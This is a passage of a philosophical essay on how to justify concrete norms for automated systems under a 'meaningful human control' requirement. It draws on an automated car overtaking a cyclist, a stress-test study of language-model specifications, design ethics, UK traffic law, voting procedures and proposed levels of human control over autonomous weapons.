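A model specification is a document that sets out how a company's language models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests on which these documents give unclear or contradictory guidance. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the paired values conflicted. In one request, a user wants a paragraph without caveats promising a company's board that cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs. Doing exactly as the user asks could harm the business.

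Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of about 300,000 scenarios. In more than 70,000, the disagreement involved most of the models. These figures provide little evidence about open requirements, because the companies did not all train their models on the same principles.

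Five of the models came from OpenAI, which had trained them to follow one published specification. Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge their answers against that specification. An answer passed unless most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers checked 1,000 random scenarios and 1,000 in which the OpenAI models had disagreed strongly, with at least two answers three or more points apart.

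| Result for the five answers | Random scenarios | Strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All passed | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some passed and some failed | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The 17.9% is most like the cyclist case. The models answered the same request very differently, and the judges accepted all the answers under the same text. OpenAI may have wanted to allow either answer, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the specification.

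The 5.1% reflects a different problem. Zhang and colleagues found that cases in which every model failed often involved contradictory or unclearly worded principles. If two principles contradict each other, no answer can satisfy both.

In the remaining 77.0% of strong disagreements between models trained on the same document, the judges accepted some answers but not others. Many of these disagreements may therefore have arisen because a model failed to follow the specification, though the judges may also have found some answers ambiguous because the text was unclear.

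The judges often disagreed as well. Each pair reached the same verdict about 70% of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 48% of the time. The judges had the same text, answers and task, and Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the principles.

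The results depended heavily on how the judges' verdicts were combined. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five answers failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote and 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. A company that used such judges to enforce its specification would have to choose between these rules.

The experiment is clearly limited as evidence about people, because language models wrote the requests, answered them and judged the answers. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five models tested. The researchers deliberately created conflicts, so their percentages do not show how often such problems occur in ordinary use. The experiment also did not test the tracking condition, which is much less detailed than the specification and probably leaves at least as much room for interpretation.

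### A direct test

None of these studies had independent teams derive norms from the same tracking condition. An experiment could give ten teams the same wording of the condition, the same traffic code, and the same description of the car and road. Each team would write its norms alone and list every further premise it used. The teams could then check one another's work for factual mistakes and misreadings. If their norms still conflicted after corrections, the lists would help show which premises were responsible.

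The choice of teams would matter. If ten teams of traffic engineers all wrote "overtake when clear", their agreement might reflect only a shared premise about when a car may break the law. In the interviews by Suryana and colleagues, only the legal specialist explicitly said the car should stay behind the cyclist, so at least one team should include lawyers.

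## Which further premises would settle the choice of norms, and what could support them?

If two teams listed every premise they used, each could end up with a valid argument for its own norm. Take again the country road where an automated car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 15 kilometres an hour, with a solid line beside it and an empty lane beyond. Both teams can start from these premises:

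1. The car must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in its circumstances.
2. The traffic code forbids drivers to cross a solid line, and a car that stays behind a cyclist makes the cyclist uncomfortable and delays its passengers.
3. When relevant reasons conflict, a car responds to them only if it acts on the ones that prevail.

One team then adds three premises of its own:

- **A1.** The legislators' reasons for a traffic law are relevant wherever the law applies.
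- **A2.** Those reasons prevail over any reason to break the law, however great the discomfort or delay.
- **A3.** A car acts on the legislators' reasons only if it does what the law says.
- **Conclusion.** The car must never cross a solid line.

The other team adds five:

- **B1.** The cyclist's comfort and the passengers' time are relevant, as well as the legislators' reasons.
- **B2.** A car acts on the legislators' reasons if it avoids the dangers they wanted to prevent.
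- **B3.** Overtaking avoids those dangers if the opposite lane is clear and the cyclist has at least 1.5 metres of space.
- **B4.** When a car can overtake and still act on the legislators' reasons, the reasons of the cyclist and the passengers prevail over any remaining reason to wait, however short the delay.
- **B5.** The car acts on the reasons of the cyclist and the passengers only if it overtakes.
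- **Conclusion.** The car must overtake whenever the opposite lane is clear and the cyclist will have at least 1.5 metres of space, whatever the line.

### Where the two arguments differ

A1 and B1 concern whose reasons count, but they are compatible. The first team can accept that the cyclist's comfort matters, because under A2 it never prevails.

The teams' real disagreement is about priority, the subject of A2 and B4. Each of these premises also sets a threshold at an extreme, "however great" in one and "however short" in the other. A third team could set the limit at five minutes. Its car would wait that long and then overtake if the lane was clear, which would violate both of the other norms.

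A3 and B2 concern what counts as responding to a legislator. A3 requires the car to do what the law says, while B2 requires it to achieve the law's purpose. A team could accept that the law always prevails and still let the car cross the line, provided it also accepted B2 and B3.

B3 is about the norm's effects, and research could refute it more easily than the other premises. It may be true of one car on one afternoon but false of the norm as a whole. Suppose the sensors wrongly report a clear lane once in 100,000 overtakes. A single owner would probably never experience this, but a fleet that overtook two million cyclists a year would pull out into oncoming traffic about 20 times a year. The first team doesn't need such a premise, because A2 and A3 apply whether or not crossing the line is dangerous.

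Neither team has a premise about what to do when the reasons do not favour one option, because A2 and B4 always determine a choice. A team that doubted both premises could add one saying that the car stays in its lane in such cases. For this road, it would write the same rule as the first team, but for a different reason. The two teams would disagree if a passenger had a heart attack, because the reasons would then clearly favour overtaking, and only A2 would keep the car behind the bicycle.

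### Support from ethical theory

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present their conditions as design requirements in the tradition of value-sensitive design, in which designers identify the human values that a technology affects and build them in from the start. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* lists thirteen values that the method's founders offer as a starting point, including privacy, trust, courtesy and calmness. The founders do not commit to an ethical theory, because they consider moral discourse "rife with disagreement".

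In *What Values in Design?*, Manders-Huits (2010) questions whether a method like this can bring moral values into design, because, she argues, it cannot distinguish genuine moral values from the "mere preferences, wishes, and whims" of the people involved. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) develop the objection in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*. They argue that designers who treat what people say they value as settling what the design should do commit the naturalistic fallacy of inferring what people ought to value from what they do value. A survey showing that nine cyclists in ten want the car to overtake would thus support premise 2, but not B4.

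Jacobs and Huldtgren want designers to adopt an ethical theory and name it at the start. The theory would give designers arguments for ranking one value above another, and naming it would let other people see which moral assumptions had gone into the product.

They doubt that a very general theory such as classical utilitarianism would be enough, because its principles are often too abstract to determine particular acts. The cyclist case supports this doubt. Suppose each overtake saves one passenger six minutes and has a one in ten million chance of killing someone. Ten million overtakes would then save about 114 years of waiting and kill one person on average. The principle of utility requires designers to compare the two, but designers still have to work out how bad it is to sit in a car for six minutes, and whether millions of small delays can add up to something worse than a death.

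Jacobs and Huldtgren prefer a "mid-level" theory, a cluster of principles for one domain that designers specify and balance when they conflict. Their examples include Beauchamp and Childress's principles of medical ethics and the capability approach, which is concerned with what people are actually able to do and be. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* applies the capability approach to health technology. Jacobs and Huldtgren's main argument for mid-level theories is that people who disagree about the foundations of morality often agree at this level. For example, a utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept that researchers must respect patients' autonomy. A design team with mixed backgrounds needs that kind of agreement.

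But the agreement may not last as the principles become more specific. Both philosophers could accept "protect vulnerable road users" and "respect the law" and then disagree about A2. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the criticism that people rank, specify and balance such principles very differently, and that it is unclear how to justify a decision between opposing principles. They also let designers choose their own theory, and the review *Ethics and Values in Design* reports that work of this kind leaves that choice to the designer. Two teams could follow this advice conscientiously, choose different theories, and arrive at A2 and B4.

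Adding more detail about the setting does not obviously help. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes Aimee van Wynsberghe's method for healthcare robots, which draws on the ethics of care. Designers consider attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, and adjust the robot to the hospital or nursing home, the task and the people involved. The assumption seems to be that the framework and all this context would resolve any conflict. Yet a machine might lift a patient more safely than a nurse, while the nurse would be quicker to notice that the patient was frightened. A designer who knew everything about the ward would still have to choose between competence and attentiveness.

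Ethical theory is more useful for eliminating premises. It is hard to think of a respectable theory on which six minutes of a passenger's time outweigh a serious risk to a cyclist's life, so an argument that relied on that premise would be hard to defend whichever theory the team chose. A2 and B4 are harder to dismiss.

### Support from coherence

In the early 1990s David DeGrazia, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, built on Richardson's idea that a person's other norms can support a specification, and called his view "specified principlism". It holds that a specification is justified to the extent that it makes the whole set of norms more coherent, meaning that the norms are consistent and help to explain one another. This view does not require a supreme principle from which to derive the rest.

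Coherence does put pressure on both teams. Suppose a traffic light is stuck on red at an empty junction. By A2 and A3, the car must wait until somebody repairs the light. If the first team finds this absurd and lets the car go, it makes an exception to a law that serves no purpose in the circumstances, and it must explain why the solid line is different. The second team has a similar problem with speed limits. If a road is straight, dry and deserted, B2 seems to let the car drive at twice the limit, which the team may not want.

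Both teams can make their norms more coherent. The first can say that a broken light's signal isn't valid, whereas the authorities put the line there on purpose. The second can say that high speed increases every danger the car has failed to detect, whereas a slow overtake leaves time to brake. Even with these changes, the two sets of norms still conflict over the cyclist.

Critics of principlism made this kind of complaint in medical ethics. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser thought that an approach with several independent principles gave people no systematic way to settle conflicts among them. Advocates of specification had offered it as a remedy for principlism's lack of a method for assigning priorities. In *Specified Principlism* (2000), Carson Strong challenged their claim that it resolves cases better than casuistry, which compares a difficult case with settled ones.

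Casuistry also has trouble with the cyclist. Most people would let a car cross the line to get round a parked van, and fewer would let it cross to overtake a tractor doing 30 kilometres an hour. A bicycle holds up traffic like the van, but it is moving like the tractor. Deciding which resemblance matters requires a norm about why drivers may pass the van. Jacobs and Huldtgren quote Beauchamp and Childress's general point that an analogy between cases requires a "connecting norm" to establish which similarities are morally relevant. The two teams would probably choose different connecting norms.

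A defender of coherence could reply that the teams have not looked at enough cases, and that one set of norms would eventually prove more coherent than the others. Nobody can rule this out in advance. But a manufacturer has to release its software long before anyone has finished the comparison, and it cannot use coherence to justify choosing its norms over a rival's if the rival's are equally coherent.

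### Support from the law

A legislature can settle a question even when people disagree about morality, and Britain has legislated on almost exactly this case. Rule 129 of The Highway Code covers double white lines where the nearer line is solid. Drivers must not cross or straddle that line, with a few exceptions. They may cross it to enter a side road or adjoining premises if that is safe. If necessary, and provided the road is clear, they may also cross it to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less.

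The invented cyclist, at 15 kilometres an hour, would fall just within the exception. A British team that accepted A1, A2 and A3 would therefore arrive at the norm "never cross except where rule 129 allows it" rather than "never cross". The bridging premises are unchanged, but premise 2 now describes a different law.

This removes one objection to overtaking but doesn't establish that the car should overtake. Rule 129 only permits drivers to cross the line, so a car that waits behind the cyclist for eight minutes also complies. British law is therefore compatible with both of the original norms when the cyclist is slow, but the exception no longer applies to a cyclist doing 20 kilometres an hour, and "overtake when clear" would then require the car to break the law.

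The wording also needs interpretation. A driver may cross "if necessary", but the rule does not define how long a delay makes crossing necessary. A team could argue that eight minutes is enough, or that overtaking is never necessary when waiting would only cause delay. The speed limit in the exception is precise, but cyclists speed up and slow down. A car could begin to overtake a cyclist travelling at 15 kilometres an hour who then speeds up to 18, and its designers would have to decide whether it should finish the manoeuvre or drop back.

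Exceptions can also be easy to miss. Rule 165, in The Highway Code's *Using the road*, forbids overtaking across a solid line and adds "but see Rule 129" in brackets. An engineer who copied the prohibition but overlooked the brackets would program a stricter rule than the law Parliament made.

A premise taken from law holds only for a certain place and time. The Highway Code's *Updates* records that the general speed limit for built-up areas in Wales fell from 30 to 20 miles an hour in September 2023. A car that crosses from England into Wales on a street with lamp posts usually has to slow down by 10 miles an hour, though a child on the pavement is equally vulnerable in both countries. Someone who thinks the law has moral authority can explain this more easily than someone who thinks only the child's safety matters, because two legislatures may reasonably choose different limits and drivers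 should respect both.

The law cannot supply that moral authority by itself. A statute requiring cars to obey every statute would be convincing only to people who already accepted that statutes should prevail. A2 therefore needs support from outside the law, perhaps from the value of democratic decisions or the danger of letting each manufacturer make exceptions for itself. These are good reasons to give the law great weight, but it is less clear that they justify the words "however great the discomfort or delay".

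In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even assuming that these weapons would follow the rules of combat better than people do. If they are right, the premise that responding to moral reasons only requires obeying the law is false, at least in war.

### Support from a fair procedure

People who cannot agree on a norm may still agree on how to choose one. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. In his view, designers do not have to discover the true moral theory. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* also proposes a procedural approach for technology meant to promote well-being.

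This is appealing because a norm can then be acceptable to people who would not have chosen it. A cyclist may prefer that cars overtake her rather than wait behind her. She still has some reason to put up with a rule that they wait if it came from a fair process in which she had a say. She has less reason to accept the same rule if a manufacturer adopted it to reduce its insurance costs.

One method Gabriel considers is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Here they would not know whether they would be the cyclist, the passenger or the driver of an oncoming lorry. They would surely reject a norm that let cars pass with only a few centimetres to spare. Their choice between waiting and overtaking is harder to predict. Cautious people might accept eight dull minutes to avoid even a tiny chance of a collision, while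 others might expect to make hundreds of such journeys and prefer to overtake.

Voting would produce a definite result, but only after somebody had chosen the voting rule. Suppose a panel of nine people ranks the three norms for the country road as follows:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Never cross | Overtake when clear | Driver decides |
| 3 | Overtake when clear | Driver decides | Never cross |
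| 2 | Driver decides | Overtake when clear | Never cross |

If the norm with the most first choices wins, the panel adopts "never cross", which gets 4 votes against 3 for "overtake when clear" and 2 for "driver decides". If the panel eliminates the least popular norm and holds a run-off, the two supporters of "driver decides" switch to "overtake when clear", which wins by 5 votes to 4. Both rules are familiar and neither is obviously unfair. "Choose the norm by a fair procedure" is therefore another general requirement that people can specify in conflicting ways. Besides the voting rule, somebody has to decide who sits on the panel and which norms go on the ballot.

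Procedures can still help. People can often agree on a voting rule before they know whom it will favour, and many institutions already have rules that their members accept. But the claim that a fair procedure chose a norm is itself a premise that can be challenged.

### A worked set of bridging rules

The most detailed attempt to state such premises concerns weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini start from three roles that people must keep whenever they share control with a weapon, rather than from the tracking condition. First, a person must act as a fail-safe and prevent unlawful attacks when the machine goes wrong, as image-recognition systems did when testers got them to mistake school buses for ostriches. Second, a person must be in a position to bear criminal responsibility for what the weapon does. Third, a moral agent must make life-and-death decisions, out of respect for the dignity of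 those under attack.

To get from these roles to particular weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini use their if–then rules, which they call "bridge rules". For each combination of mission, place and weapon, a rule prescribes one of five levels of control, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- **L1:** a person selects the targets and starts any attack.
- **L2:** a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
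- **L3:** a program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
- **L4:** a program selects and attacks targets under the supervision of a person who can stop it.
- **L5:** a program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

By default, every weapon would have to operate at L1 or L2. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, and Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest what these might be:

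| Context | Least human control they might accept |
|---|---|
| Any use for which states have not agreed an exception | L2 |
| A planned attack on targets that people chose beforehand | L3 |
| An attack on people or crewed vehicles in a fully structured setting without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas | L3 |
| Purely defensive use against objects, such as incoming shells | L4 |

A weapon's behaviour is harder to predict if it searches an area for a long time, learns its own way of making decisions or operates in a swarm, and this counts in favour of L1 or L2. The proposal restricts L4 to defence against objects partly because people tend to trust a machine too much when their only task is to overrule it.

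Amoroso and Tamburrini treat L5 as incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on space and time are tight enough that targeting decisions can still be reliably traced to people. If soldiers fire a salvo of missiles at a particular line of tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same one, then strictly speaking each missile picks its own target. They still class this attack as L1, because the people who launched it had already chosen all the tanks. They are more doubtful about Britain's Brimstone missile, which in one mode searches a designated "kill box" for targets. In 2007, the Royal Air Force asked for a modified version that let a person select the target by laser, because the autonomous mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

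These rules are far more useful to an engineer than the three roles alone. She can look up the level of control required for a given weapon, mission and place, and build for it. The default also covers cases nobody has thought about. Amoroso and Tamburrini defend its strictness by pointing to people's uncertainty about how such weapons will behave.

Yet the three roles do not imply the table. The International Committee of the Red Cross shares many of these concerns but has proposed different rules. As Amoroso and Tamburrini describe its position, weapons aimed at people would need L1 or L2 everywhere, while weapons aimed at objects could operate at L4 under further constraints. Suppose a program picks out enemy soldiers in an empty desert and an officer approves each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini could accept this if states had agreed to it, but the Red Cross would not. Now suppose a supervised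 weapon finds and attacks an unmanned radar station that nobody had identified beforehand. The Red Cross might allow this, but by default Amoroso and Tamburrini would not.

The disagreement over the desert depends on a moral premise about dignity. L3 is enough if respect for a soldier requires only that a person approve the decision to kill him, but not if it requires that a person select him as a target. The disagreement over the radar station depends more on who should bear the burden of proof when nobody has agreed on a rule.

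A strict default has its own drawbacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise blanket bans on autonomy because they would prohibit missile shields such as Israel's Iron Dome, whose defensive use has been relatively uncontroversial. But under their own default, such a shield would have to operate at L1 or L2 until states agreed on an exception, and people may be too slow to choose among incoming rockets one at a time. They also want states to agree on exceptions by consensus, which could let one government block an exception that all the others supported. They would probably answer that letting each country review its own weapons is worse, because the criteria can differ radically and a government can relax them when they become inconvenient. The American directive on autonomous weapons, for instance, allows senior officials to override its own policy.

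### Where the justification stops

Each of these grounds needs a further premise to support it. A2 might rest on the authority of the legislature, which might rest on the value of democracy, but a critic can still ask why a democratic vote should decide what happens on an empty road. Whatever the team answers, the critic can ask for a reason again. If every bridging premise needs another to support it, no team could finish justifying its norm.

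The same regress threatens any justification, including for scientific claims, and people do not usually conclude that all claims are equally good. There are three familiar ways to stop it. We can reach a premise that needs no further support, such as the claim that a stranger's death is bad. We can accept that premises support one another, as Richardson and DeGrazia do. Or we can stop at a decision by someone with the standing to make it.

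Two teams that want to settle a dispute do not have to trace their premises all the way back. They need only go far enough to find premises they share that also decide the case. The first team may believe that laws bind everyone, and the second that laws matter only for their results, yet both might accept this argument:

- **C1.** The car must follow a norm that the tracking condition and the facts do not rule out.
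- **C2.** Among those norms, it must follow the one that the road authority adopts by its established public procedure.
- **C3.** "Never cross" and "overtake when clear" are both among those norms, and the authority has adopted "never cross".
- **Conclusion.** The car must never cross a solid line.

A member of the second team can think that the authority chose badly in adopting "never cross" and still agree that the car should wait, much as a voter can accept a government she voted against. The tracking condition then only has to exclude unacceptable norms, so it matters much less that more than one norm satisfies it.

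The argument fits traffic fairly well. Countries already have road authorities, most of the people whom a traffic rule affects can vote or complain, and an authority that makes a mistake can correct it. The argument fits weapons badly, because the civilians under a drone have no say in the procedures of the state that launched it, so that state's decision gives them little reason to accept the norm. An international agreement might give them more reason, but only if their own government represented them in it, and many governments do not represent the people they govern.

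C1 also leaves some of the original difficulty in place, because people must already know which reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is enough before they can list the acceptable norms. Everyone can agree to exclude a norm that lets a car pass within a few centimetres of a cyclist, but a norm of 1 metre is harder to classify. One team may think the authority is free to adopt it, while another may see it as a failure to respond to the cyclist at all. If the authority both draws up the list and chooses from it, the tracking condition no longer constrains the authority. For the condition to do so, a court, an inspector or a public inquiry must be able to say that a norm was never eligible.

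If a manufacturer relies on C2, its cars must also adapt when the authority changes the rule. The test is whether they would start to overtake if the authority allowed it. If a manufacturer wrote "never cross" into its software because that was the cheapest option, and would leave it there whatever the authority decided, it has the right norm for now but cannot appeal to C2 to justify it.

Finally, C2 does not settle cases the authority has not decided. The manufacturer then needs an interim rule, and could borrow Amoroso and Tamburrini's idea of a strict default. But it is not obvious which rule would be strict on a road, because staying behind the line protects oncoming traffic but leaves the cyclist with a car behind them for eight minutes.
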